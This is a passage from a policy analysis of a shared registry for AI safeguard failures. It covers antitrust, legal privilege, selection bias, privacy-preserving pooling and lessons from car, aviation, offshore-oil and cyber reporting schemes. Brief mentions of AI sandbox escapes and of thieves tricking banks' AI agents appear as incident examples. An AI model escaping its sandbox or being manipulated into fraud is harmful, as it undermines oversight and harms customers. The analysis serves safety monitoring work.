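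On 15 September, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected antitrust exemptions for AI companies, with Hawley answering "Absolutely not." Their comments appeared in a Politico report that Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the committee had passed its version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on military technology (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether it was still in the bill.

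Companies may not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September that the company saw no need for one to work with Anthropic and Google, and pointed to airlines as a precedent. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI has an interest in playing down the legal risk of a project it has already begun, but an outside lawyer's agreement makes its position more credible.

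In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

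Another respondent doubted that safety could ever justify a loss of competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected that defence. A registry is easier to defend because it can improve safety without suppressing competition, and it could even increase competition by helping buyers choose between filters.

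A registry that collects past outcomes through a steward and excludes prices and plans probably needs no antitrust exemption. Legal uncertainty could still deter cautious companies, so the organisers could describe their design to the Department of Justice and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter would not stop a private company or a state from suing, but it would make joining easier to defend to a company's board.

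### Protecting safety reports from lawsuits

An antitrust exemption would not stop an injured customer from using a company's safety reports in court. US health care has a separate law for this problem, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send safety reports and analyses to federally listed patient safety organisations. With some exceptions, courts cannot make anyone hand over this material, and lawyers cannot use it as evidence.

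The privilege does not cover original records, such as a patient's chart, or information that a hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. Under a similar law for AI, a court could still obtain a bank's log of a fraudulent message. The law would protect the registry's comparison with other banks and the reviewers' note on why the filter missed the message. The existing law applies only to health care, so banks and most AI companies would need new legislation.

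State courts have limited the protection where it conflicts with other duties. In 2014 Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the act to withhold the kind of incident report that state rules required it to keep. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the act did not override patients' right under the state constitution to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the protection more broadly, holding that a document can remain protected even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

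These conflicts matter for AI because many new laws require companies to report incidents. If a company must report a sandbox escape to a state, it may be unable to claim that the same account is privileged in a registry. Legislators would need to specify which records belong to the mandatory reporting system and which belong to the registry, or companies might send the registry as little as possible.

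Critics object that privilege can hide negligence. Suppose a bank's reviewers find that its filter has missed 40 fraudulent messages with attachments, and managers ignore their warning. A customer who later loses money could obtain the log of their own transaction but might never learn that the bank knew about the pattern, even though proof of this could decide the case.

Supporters reply that without protection the reviewers might never have looked for the pattern or written it down. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many candid reports hospitals would have written without the act. A reasonable compromise would extend the privilege to analysis but not to logs, contracts or evidence of what managers did. It could also let a judge release a report that reveals deliberate concealment. GovAI's proposed safe harbours for early, candid reports could encourage disclosure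 without giving every safety document the same secrecy.

### How voluntary membership biases the results

If joining the registry is voluntary, its members may differ from the rest of the industry. Suppose 100 deployers handle equal traffic and detect all their failures. Half are careful and have 10 failures per 100,000 exposures, while the other half are careless and have 50. Most of the careful companies join, but few of the careless ones do.

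| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Registry members | 40 | 10 | 18 |
| Members after five leave | 40 | 5 | 14.4 |

The registry's average of 18 understates the industry's failure rate by 40%. If five careless members then leave to avoid awkward questions, the average falls by another 20%, even though no safeguard has improved. The steward should therefore calculate trends using only companies that were members throughout the period, and publish how many left and their last results.

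The bias could also make members look worse than the industry as a whole, if companies join because they have just had a serious failure and want help, or because a new legal privilege would protect their records. The registry's own data cannot show which kind of company is staying out.

Adjusting for size, industry and case mix would help only if those features explain who joins. A deployer's carefulness may also affect whether it joins, and is harder to record. Heart patients who stayed out of the Swedish TASTE trial died at more than three times the rate of those who took part, and a similar gap could exist between registry members and other deployers. If members average 18 failures per 100,000, and the half of the industry's traffic outside the registry could have a rate anywhere from zero to 100, the industry average could be anywhere from 9 to 59.

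Estimates of a safeguard's effect can be biased too. A monitor may prevent many failures at companies that respond to its alarms within minutes and almost none at companies that ignore them. If only the companies that respond quickly join the registry, even a perfect randomised trial among members would overstate how well the monitor would work at other companies.

Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends requiring relevant organisations to report covered incidents to an independent external body as part of a hybrid system. A registry could similarly require basic counts from every large deployer and leave the more sensitive detailed records voluntary. But a law can more easily make a company submit a number than make it look hard for failures, so companies required to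 report would still need audits and planted test cases.

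## Pooling results without revealing each company's data

Companies that fear leaks, lawsuits or rivals might still contribute to a registry if nobody else could see their individual figures. A registry can use several methods to calculate a group's results while hiding some or all of what each member reported. But methods that hide more make the results harder to check and explain.

### Four arrangements

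The simplest arrangement is for members to send their records to a trusted third party, the steward, which keeps them confidential. Hospitals do this in the surgical registry NSQIP. Members have to trust that nobody will steal the records, leak them by accident or obtain them through a court.

In site-by-site analysis, the steward sends every member the same program, each member runs it on its own data, and only summaries go back to the steward. Secure multiparty computation goes further by using cryptography to calculate a joint result from all members' data without anyone, including the steward, seeing another member's input.

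The steward can also add noise by raising or lowering each total by a random amount before publishing it. Noise protects only the published totals, so a registry could combine it with any of the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the steward sees | What members see | What analysts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Every member's records | Their own results and the group's | Almost anything, including building new case-mix models and investigating odd results |
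| Site-by-site analysis | A summary from each member | Their own records and the group's results | Counts, rates and many statistical models, if all members store their data in the same format |
| Secure multiparty computation | The final result | Their own data and the final result | Calculations planned in advance; sums and averages are the easiest |
| Published totals with noise | Depends on how the steward collected the data | Approximate totals | Study large groups and common failures, but not small counts |

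### Adding up three secret numbers

Suppose deployers A, B and C had 7, 12 and 3 safeguard failures last month and want to know only the total. They can use secret sharing, a basic technique of secure multiparty computation. Each deployer splits its count into three random pieces, chosen so that the last two digits of their sum give the count. For example, A splits 7 into 41, 92 and 74, which add up to 207. A keeps 41, sends 92 to B and sends 74 to C.

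| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 41 | 92 | 74 | 207 | 07 |
| B's count | 60 | 17 | 35 | 112 | 12 |
| C's count | 28 | 94 | 81 | 203 | 03 |
| Last two digits of each column's sum | 29 | 03 | 90 | 122 | **22** |

Each deployer adds up the pieces it holds and announces the last two digits. The three announced numbers, 29, 3 and 90, add up to 122, and the last two digits give the total, 22. A has seen one piece of B's count, the number 60, but B was equally likely to send 60 whatever its count was. Keeping only two digits works here because the true total is below 100, and real systems use much larger numbers.

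The deployers learn only the total and what they can calculate from it. A can subtract its own 7 failures and work out that B and C had 15 between them. If A and B compare their figures, they can work out that C had 3. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because anyone who knows the total and two of the counts can calculate the third.

### How totals expose a member

Outsiders can do the same by comparing two totals. If the registry publishes a total of 22 failures for all three deployers and later publishes 19 for the same month without C, any reader can calculate that C had 3. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) warns that correct statistics can also expose people when someone combines them with other information. For example, if A discloses its 7 failures to investors and B's 12 come out in a lawsuit, the published total reveals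 C's 3.

A minimum group size helps but is not enough by itself. If the steward publishes totals only for groups of at least five members, which also suits competition law's preference for aggregated data, it will publish neither the 22 nor the 19. But if 20 members have 140 failures and the 19 members other than C have 137, both groups are large enough to publish, and subtracting one total from the other shows that C had three failures. The steward therefore also has to check that no two published totals cover groups that differ by only a few members.

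Noise can protect C even when someone knows all the other counts. The best-known method, differential privacy, adds enough noise that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one member's data were missing. The amount depends on how far one member could change the total, and on a privacy setting called ε (epsilon), where a lower value means more privacy and more noise. In a common version, the noise has a typical size, or scale, of

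scale = (largest possible effect of one member) / ε

and stays within about three times that scale 95% of the time.

Suppose the steward counts at most 20 failures from any deployer and sets ε to 1. The noise then has a scale of 20 and will usually be between −60 and +60. The true total for A, B and C is 22, so the published total would usually be between −38 and 82, a range too wide to be useful. With 300 deployers and the same average, the true total would be 2,200, and an error of 60 would be less than 3%.

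Less noise would make the small total more useful but would protect C less. With a scale of 1, the published figure would usually be between 19 and 25. Someone who knew A's and B's counts could infer that C probably had no more than six failures, and so did better than either of them. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection. If the steward released the same total 100 times, adding fresh noise with a scale of 20 each time, the average would usually be within about six of the true total.

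Clark, Garfinkel and claffy argue in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* that the method suits company data poorly because such datasets often include few companies, and companies differ from one another more than people do. The method also does not address a harm that companies care about. In their example, 100 companies report what share of their computers have the latest security update. With ε at 1, the noise in the average will usually be within three percentage points. If no company has updated anything, readers will still learn that the average is close to zero, and every company will look bad. A safeguard registry would have the same problem if it published the share of members that audit their filters and that share was close to zero.

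Clark and colleagues recommend designing questions whose answers are useful but unlikely to expose anyone. In their example, the registry could count how many companies have updated more than half of their computers. If the count were zero, each company could still claim to have updated 49%.

### SCRAM: pooling losses under encryption

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a platform called SCRAM to pool cyberattack data that companies would not otherwise share. Each company encrypts a spreadsheet with the same layout. A central server adds up the matching cells without decrypting them, and nobody can read the result until every company has used its own key to unlock it. The companies do not have to trust the server, but a company that withheld its key could leave everyone without a result.

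MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes the first run, in which seven large companies (six, according to a later paper by the team) pooled data on 50 incidents. Failures to stop malware, block unauthorised network ports and manage security logs each cost the group more than $1 million. Every company had said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through such ports caused some of the high losses.

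*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports a run with 25 large US companies from one industry group. The companies rated how fully they had adopted 22 security controls and reported every incident since January 2021 that cost more than $5,000. They reported four incidents over two and a half years, with a total cost of $580,000. This works out to 0.064 incidents per company per year, at an average cost of $145,000 per incident.

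With so few incidents, readers can infer a good deal about each one from the totals. The companies blamed each incident on up to five failed controls, and the analysis divided its cost equally among them. A failure to evaluate employees' skills accounted for $325,000 of the losses, poor training for $90,000, two backup controls for $75,000 each and multi-factor authentication for $15,000. An incident blamed only on employees' skills therefore cost at most $325,000, and one blamed on several controls cost at most $300,000 (four controls at $75,000 each). Reynolds and colleagues estimated from other totals that the largest loss was about $450,000, but a loss that large is possible only if it combines the two incidents that one company reported.

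The encryption worked as intended, because nobody had to see any company's spreadsheet to make these calculations. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed more formally that SCRAM's totals can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The thesis also found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two new ones, one of which groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group.

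Because of the encryption, the researchers also could not see which company had suffered which loss, so they could not test whether better controls lead to smaller losses, the question that matters most to a safeguard registry. Instead, they assumed that the largest loss belonged to a company with security 30% below average and the smallest to one 15% above, and fitted a curve through those points and the average. Because the curve is based on this assumption, it is not evidence that the controls work. The platform could in principle calculate the real relationship under encryption, but Reynolds and colleagues say the tools for this are still in development.

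Adding members to a registry may not add many incidents to its pooled data. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues) used encrypted data from 83 municipalities. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives a rate of 0.016 incidents per municipality per year, which implies an expected one or two incidents a year among 83 municipalities. Pooling encrypted data would work much better for frequent outcomes such as false blocks.

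### Sentinel: sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses site-by-site analysis to look for harm from medicines already on sale. Its Sentinel System began full operation in 2016 and covers at least 100 million people, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Insurers and health care providers keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes bleeding, for example, they can all run the same analysis and return their results.

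This leaves more room for new questions than adding up a fixed spreadsheet does. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that Sentinel can match similar patients, monitor results as they accumulate and fit a single statistical model across sites. They credit it with detecting risks from blood thinners, diabetes drugs and opioids, but say it has also had failures. According to notes from an FDA meeting with industry, the agency has judged Sentinel insufficient for some safety questions, though the system now routinely searches for unsuspected risks and has done so for eight products.

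Sentinel's design may change. In March 2026 the FDA sought information for the next version, which would involve a "Data Broker-led model" for data access, according to SamSearch's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). It is unclear whether the records would stay with the organisations that now hold them.

A safeguard registry could work like the current Sentinel. The steward might ask every bank how many messages with attachments each version of its filter checked in June and how many known failures resulted. Each bank would run the query and return a small table without sending any customer's message. Unlike with SCRAM, the steward would know which bank sent which table, so it could ask a bank to check its records if its table looked wrong. But a court could order the steward to hand over the tables, and the banks would have to maintain the common format. AI companies have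 no standard record of safeguard failures to convert into that format, as insurers did with their billing records.

### Keeping code from hospitals and patient data from manufacturers

Hospitals hold private patient records, and manufacturers of medical AI want to keep their code confidential. Coleman and Pencina propose a voluntary system for monitoring riskier AI devices that would protect both. For devices that keep learning after they go on sale, the manufacturer would repeat its original tests on the hospital's copy after one month, three months, six months and a year, then annually. If the tests needed hospital data, software would hide the patient records from the manufacturer and the code from the hospital.

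For devices whose output is inherently unpredictable, the system would continuously track errors in real use, including false positives and false negatives. An AI agent at each hospital would turn these error records into anonymous summaries for a shared registry. Comparing hospitals would help show whether poor results had a local cause, such as staff training, or came from the device itself, which the manufacturer would then have to fix.

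Coleman and Pencina have not yet tested this system, and it has some weaknesses. Repeating the original tests would show whether the device had changed, but not whether it still suited a hospital whose patients had changed. The AI agents could misread records, and people outside the hospital would see only the summaries. Hospitals and manufacturers would review bad trends before deciding whether to tell the FDA, which would give a manufacturer a chance to blame the hospital for a faulty product.

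The same division could work for a bank that buys a filter. The supplier could regularly run a fixed set of attacks against the bank's copy without seeing customers' messages. The bank could count failures in real traffic without seeing how the filter works.

### What encryption makes harder

Encryption also hides false numbers. If C had 30 failures but entered 3, the three deployers would calculate a total of 22, and nobody could tell from the result that it should have been 49. Audits would have to check the number at the company, before encryption. Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge that they use self-reported data, which they cannot clean in the usual way.

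Honest mistakes are also harder to find. If C typed 300 instead of 3, the total would be 319, and the steward would not know which company to ask. The software could reject any entry above 100, but that would also reject a correct entry that high, which is the kind of result a registry most needs to investigate.

A simple form of case-mix adjustment is still possible. Members could add up their combined exposures and failures in each risk class under encryption, and each could then use the pooled rates to calculate its own observed-to-expected ratio privately. SCRAM similarly gives companies a formula for comparing themselves with the group. But the steward could not check whether a member had labelled its requests correctly, or search the records for a risk factor that the classes left out. Using more classes would make the adjustment fairer but leave fewer failures in each class, so the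 totals would reveal more about individual members.

### Choosing an arrangement for each stage

A pilot should probably use a trusted third party, because the pilot's definitions will need correcting and reviewers can correct them only if they can read the disputed cases. A few volunteer companies could limit their risk by sending old records with customers' details removed.

Encryption could help recruit companies that refuse to trust any steward. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that many companies were interested in SCRAM but wanted to see its first results before contributing. A safeguard registry could begin with one encrypted calculation of something common and easy to define, such as the staff time members spend on false alarms. It should avoid detailed breakdowns at first, because totals from a small group reveal the most about each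 company.

Once the definitions are stable, site-by-site analysis would suit the regular monthly counts. The steward could still ask new questions and trace strange results to a particular member. Auditors could read the underlying records on the member's premises. Members could keep using encryption for a few sensitive figures, such as financial losses. Adding noise makes sense mainly for public reports, once the registry has hundreds of members and the totals are large enough to remain useful.

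## Who should run the registry: lessons from aviation, cars, oil and cybersecurity

No matter how members pool their data, someone has to run the registry, pay for it and decide who sees what. Competitors in other industries have made these choices. In the United States, car makers, airlines and offshore oil companies send safety data to an outside body, but a similar plan to share data on cyberattacks stalled.

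| Scheme | Who holds the data | Who pays | Must companies take part? | Who sees named results | How the steward checks the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTS: safety features in cars | MITRE, a non-profit | US Department of Transportation | No | MITRE; each car maker sees its own | Crashes come from police reports |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System: mistakes and hazards in flying | The space agency NASA | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No | Nobody, once NASA has removed the names | Analysts can call the person who reported |
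| ASIAS: airlines' flight data | MITRE | Mainly the FAA | No | MITRE; each airline sees its own | Much of the data comes from flight recorders |
| SafeOCS: failures of offshore safety equipment | Bureau of Transportation Statistics | The offshore safety regulator | Yes, for critical equipment | The bureau | Comparison with records of who was drilling |
| Cyber incident repository (a proposal) | Never settled | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for the planning | No | Nobody; reports would be anonymous | Never settled |

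### Car makers, police reports and MITRE

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) measures how well features such as automatic emergency braking prevent crashes. Its members are car makers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, stores the data and leads the analysis.

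According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the founders adapted the airlines' programme, ASIAS, to form the partnership in 2018. MITRE's *Partnership to Improve Safety on America's Roads Expands* says Subaru and Mazda joined the original six car makers. By 2026, 13 makers with about 90% of new US car sales had contributed data, though not all of them to every study. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) mentions a study of effectiveness from 2022, four years after the partnership began.

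Each maker gives MITRE a list of the cars it has sold, with every car's identification number and safety features. MITRE then looks for those numbers in police crash reports. The largest dataset so far covers 98 million cars and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states, and 7.7 million of the cars in those crashes were on the makers' lists.

Under this arrangement, makers don't have to report their own failures, because the police have already recorded the crashes. It also stops a maker from making its results look better by searching less carefully for failures. AI companies have no equivalent of the police report, so most of what a safeguard registry needs would come from the companies whose safeguards had failed.

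### Comparing with crashes the feature cannot affect

Measuring the effect of automatic emergency braking requires knowing how much cars are driven as well as how often they crash, because some spend far more time in traffic than others. Makers rarely know how far each car has travelled, so PARTS uses a method called quasi-induced exposure. Automatic braking should stop a car from hitting the one in front, but should make little difference to how often another driver hits it from behind. PARTS therefore uses the number of times a group of cars is struck from behind as a rough measure of how much those cars are on the road.

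The estimated reduction in crashes is

1 − (S₁ / C₁) / (S₀ / C₀)

where S is the number of cars that struck the one in front and C is the number struck from behind. The subscript 1 means cars with automatic braking, and 0 means cars without it. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) provides counts for a smaller group of cars.

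| | With automatic braking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Struck the car in front (S) | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Struck from behind (C) | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| S divided by C | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |

Relative to the control crashes, the cars with automatic braking struck the car in front about 53% less often, or 48% less often after adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet. They struck others more often in total only because they were driven far more.

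This study also had mileage data, so PARTS could test its usual method. Dividing crashes by miles driven, with the same adjustments, gave a reduction of 50%, close to the 48% from control crashes. Per mile, cars with automatic braking were struck from behind 6% less often (95% confidence interval 1% to 10%), though a more cautious calculation widened the interval to include zero. If the 6% is real, the control crashes understate how much those cars were driven, and the true reduction is about 51% instead of 48%.

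The opposite error would have mattered more. If automatic braking had made cars stop so abruptly that more drivers ran into them, the number of control crashes would have risen and the feature would have looked better than it was.

A safeguard registry could use the same method when deployers cannot count the attacks they face. In an invented example, banks with a filter on their AI agents record 40 cases in which a thief tricked an agent and 1,000 cases of fraud with stolen cards. Banks without the filter record 90 and 900. If card fraud is a fair measure of how many thieves target each group, the filter prevents 1 − (40/1,000) / (90/900), or 60%, of the tricks that would otherwise succeed. But thieves who find the agent too hard to trick might turn to stolen cards instead, which would raise card fraud at the protected banks and exaggerate the filter's benefit. The registry would need to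 test control events such as card fraud, as PARTS tested its own, before relying on them.

### What the car data show

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) contains its latest estimates for automatic emergency braking.

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| With a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
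| With a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The benefit is smaller in the worst crashes, possibly because of high speeds and impaired drivers, which the systems were not designed to handle. Newer systems seem to work better. The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

Other features did much less. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant injury crashes by 8.5%. Systems that only warn drivers when they drift out of their lane had no statistically significant effect on how often cars left the road. The partnership deserves credit because companies that sell these features agreed to publish such results, although without naming the maker behind any figure.

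Pooling also makes it possible to study unusual conditions. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) covers 495,253 cars that struck the one in front, only 1,944 of them on ice or frost. On dry roads, 20.6% of the striking cars had automatic braking, compared with 38.2% of those struck from behind. On ice or frost, the shares were 30.5% and 36.0%. Putting these shares into the formula gives a reduction of about 58% on dry roads and 22% on ice or frost. These figures are crude, and the study does not present them as estimates of effectiveness. Regional differences in which cars people drive could explain some of the gap. Still, the difference gives engineers a good reason to investigate, and a single maker might have had too few icy crashes to notice it.

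The PARTS data have two gaps that a safeguard registry should avoid. PARTS counts a car as having a feature if the maker installed it, even if the driver had switched it off. It also does not separate camera-only systems from those that add radar. An AI registry would have the same gaps if it recorded only which companies had bought a filter.

Protecting the makers also limits what buyers can learn. PARTS reports on a class of vehicle only if the class includes models from at least three makers. A buyer can find out that automatic braking roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, but not which maker's system works best.

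The partnership's effect is harder to show. PARTS (2025) credits the partnership with helping car makers refine their features, but that is the partnership's own account. The improvement in newer cars might have happened anyway, since makers also learn from their own tests and from competitors.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

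The FAA, which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now report problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts can call them for details before removing their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

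These reports lead to warnings about particular hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly lit runway. Like other voluntary incident reports, they cannot provide failure rates. A comparable system for AI would complement a registry by letting engineers and clerks report failures that their managers had left out of it. However, a bank clerk has no licence at stake and is more likely to fear the employer than a regulator, so the system would have to offer protection against dismissal instead of the promise made to pilots.

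Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) is closer to a registry. Since 2007 it has combined airlines' reports with data from the recorders on their aircraft. Because the recorders also cover uneventful flights, analysts can calculate, for example, what share of landings at an airport followed an approach that was too fast. An airline can then see whether its own share is unusual.

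NHTSA describes ASIAS as a successful model, but its effect on safety is hard to isolate. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an older partnership between the industry and the FAA, reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Most of that decline came before ASIAS started.

### Oil companies that must report

The offshore programme, SafeOCS, requires companies to report equipment failures but keeps the reports from the regulator's inspectors. In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The US offshore regulator later required companies to report failures of blowout preventers, the sets of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics has collected these reports since 2016.

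SafeOCS is the closest of the five schemes to a registry of AI safeguards because it tracks failures of blowout preventers, which are safeguards too. Companies report faulty parts even if they find them in a routine test and no oil has escaped. The bureau can calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of days the equipment was in use. It can also compare the reports with the regulator's drilling records to spot a company that drilled all year and reported nothing.

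Federal law allows the bureau to use the data only for statistics. The bureau cannot give a company's reports to inspectors for enforcement, and an employee who knowingly discloses them can face up to five years in prison. This gives companies a strong reason to be candid, but it also means inspectors cannot use the reports to find the rig with the most failures. They have to wait for a pattern to appear in the published totals or discover the problem themselves.

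### The cyber repository that stalled

In the 2010s DHS planned a repository where companies could anonymously record cyberattacks. Route Fifty's *DHS preps Cyber Incident Data Repository* (2017) traces the idea to talks in 2012 about how to encourage better security. Insurers could charge less to companies with effective controls, but they needed data to know which ones worked.

A working group of insurers and company security chiefs developed the plan. In a 2015 paper, DHS and the group proposed that members use the repository to identify effective controls and compare themselves with their peers. A safeguard registry would do almost exactly the same thing. TechTarget's *DHS cyberinsurance research could improve security* lists 16 categories of data, including the cost of an attack and which controls had failed.

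In April 2017 the repository was still a demonstration. Nextgov's *The Government Wants a Thriving Cyber Insurance Market* (2017) reports that the group was filling it with realistic but fake data, hoping to convince companies that it was secure enough for real records. TechTarget's article suggests that DHS had been collecting breach data since 2014, but Nextgov's account is more detailed and draws on the project's leader. An archived copy of CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance* from December 2020 still refers to a future repository. NIST, which also worked on the project, describes it as a proof of concept for research and education. The repository does not appear to have become a working national system.

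DHS does not seem to have explained why, but the working group had listed some likely reasons in advance, in a paper that DHS published on eight obstacles to sharing. They include fear of commercial disadvantage, hurdles inside each company, doubts about the repository's value and the difficulty of getting enough companies to take part. Paperwork was probably not the main problem, since NIST estimated that a response would take about 45 minutes, though getting a company's lawyers to approve it could easily have taken longer.

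Like the cyber repository, PARTS was voluntary and promised anonymity, but its members had to share much less. Car makers supplied lists of equipment, while the repository needed companies to describe how attackers had got past their defenses. Six makers were enough to start PARTS because a few companies sell most cars. Attacks are spread across thousands of businesses, so an early member of the repository would have given away sensitive information and received little in return. A safeguard registry would share the repository's main difficulty because it also depends on companies admitting failures. It should therefore start with a small group of companies that can learn from one another immediately, and take as much of its data as possible from existing logs.

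Congress later made reporting mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The requirement depends on detailed rules that CISA had not finished by late 2025. CISA also revived the insurance working group to understand what good security looks like, the same question the original repository was supposed to answer.

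### Five possible stewards

An industry body could start soonest. Its members know how their safeguards work, can agree on technical definitions quickly and may trust one another's engineers more than they trust a government office. SAFE, the technology companies' proposed incident exchange, would follow this model. The main danger is capture, where the organisations being examined gain control of the body that examines them. Members could define failures narrowly, avoid awkward questions or delay a damaging report until the product has changed.

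A regulator can make companies report and can inspect their logs if the figures look wrong. It could also act on what it finds, for instance by ordering a bank to replace a dangerous filter. But experience with pilots suggests people report less freely to an organisation that can punish them. Companies might send the minimum and keep their most useful analysis in their lawyers' files.

A statistical agency can avoid this problem. It can receive compulsory reports under strong confidentiality rules, as in SafeOCS, and it doesn't sell products or collect fines. The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal for a similar agency, a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. But such an agency may be slow. If it needed two years to approve a new form, it would be asking about safeguards that companies had already replaced. It would also have to compete with AI companies for staff who understand the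 systems.

Insurers have the clearest financial interest in knowing which safeguards reduce losses, and they can reward members with lower premiums. For cars, insurers already fund the Highway Loss Data Institute, which pools their claims and publishes losses by make and model without needing the car makers' permission. But an insurer learns only of incidents that lead to a claim, so it would not hear about most near misses and false blocks. A deployer might also worry that its insurer would use a candid report to raise its premium or reject a claim. A registry run by insurers would therefore have to keep members' reports away from the staff who set prices and handle claims.

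Finally, a university could run the registry. Researchers want to publish, have experience with study design and usually have no power over the members. The University of Michigan already advises PARTS, and MIT researchers built the SCRAM platform for pooling cyber losses. But a registry has to last longer than most research grants, and it needs staff who can answer members' urgent questions after the doctoral student who wrote the software has left. AI companies also fund university research, so a university would not automatically be independent of them.

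A university or an independent non-profit such as MITRE seems the best choice to run a pilot registry, because the work will mostly be testing definitions and methods. If reporting later becomes compulsory, a statistical agency could better protect the data and keep the registry going.

### Money and votes

Control over the steward's budget and publications matters more than its name. The US Department of Transportation pays the full cost of PARTS, so fees don't keep car makers from joining. But a change in government priorities could end the funding.

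Membership fees would reduce that risk but give large members more influence. A company that supplied half of all exposures and paid in proportion would fund half the budget, so the registry would find it hard to ignore a threat to leave. The registry could cap each member's share at 10% of the budget and ask governments or charitable foundations to cover the rest for several years at a time.

Voting rules can have the same effect. In PARTS, each participant, including the regulator, has one vote, and nothing goes ahead until everyone agrees. This makes it safer for companies to join, but it also means any member could block a study it expected to do badly in. There is no public sign that this has happened, and the weak results for lane warnings are some evidence against it. But those results reflected equally badly on the whole industry, so they are a weaker test than a study that singled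 out one maker would be.

A safeguard registry could let members comment on definitions and correct errors in their own data while leaving the choice of analyses to the steward. A board drawn mostly from outside the industry could oversee the steward. The steward should commit to a publication date before anyone sees the results.

### Who has to join, and who sees the results

Voluntary membership suits a new registry. Companies that want to take part will help correct bad definitions, whereas a legal duty might make those definitions hard to change before anyone has tested them. The main weakness is that careless companies can stay away. PARTS overcame this in a car market with few large sellers, but there are far more AI deployers.

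Compulsory reporting could reach those companies, although members who see no benefit might submit careless data. As a middle option, customers could require membership. A government could make it a condition of its AI contracts, or a bank could require it of the companies that supply its agents. Membership would still be legally voluntary, but it would help suppliers win business. Customers should require suppliers to report accurately and pass audits, not to have a low failure rate, which would give them a reason to hide failures.

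Private feedback lets members admit a problem without revealing it to customers and attackers, though they can also ignore it. Public rankings put pressure on poor performers and help buyers choose, but companies may respond by turning away difficult users, as surgeons might turn away the sickest patients.

The registry could avoid some of this conflict by naming safeguards instead of deployers. If at least five deployers used the same filter, the steward could publish the filter's pooled miss rate and false-block rate under its product name. Buyers would learn which filters work, and no individual bank's results would become public. Publishing pooled results would not help with permission limits or human approval, which each company designs for itself. It would also put pressure on filter suppliers, which might forbid customers to share their results. Deployers should therefore secure the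 right to report to a registry when they sign a supplier's contract.

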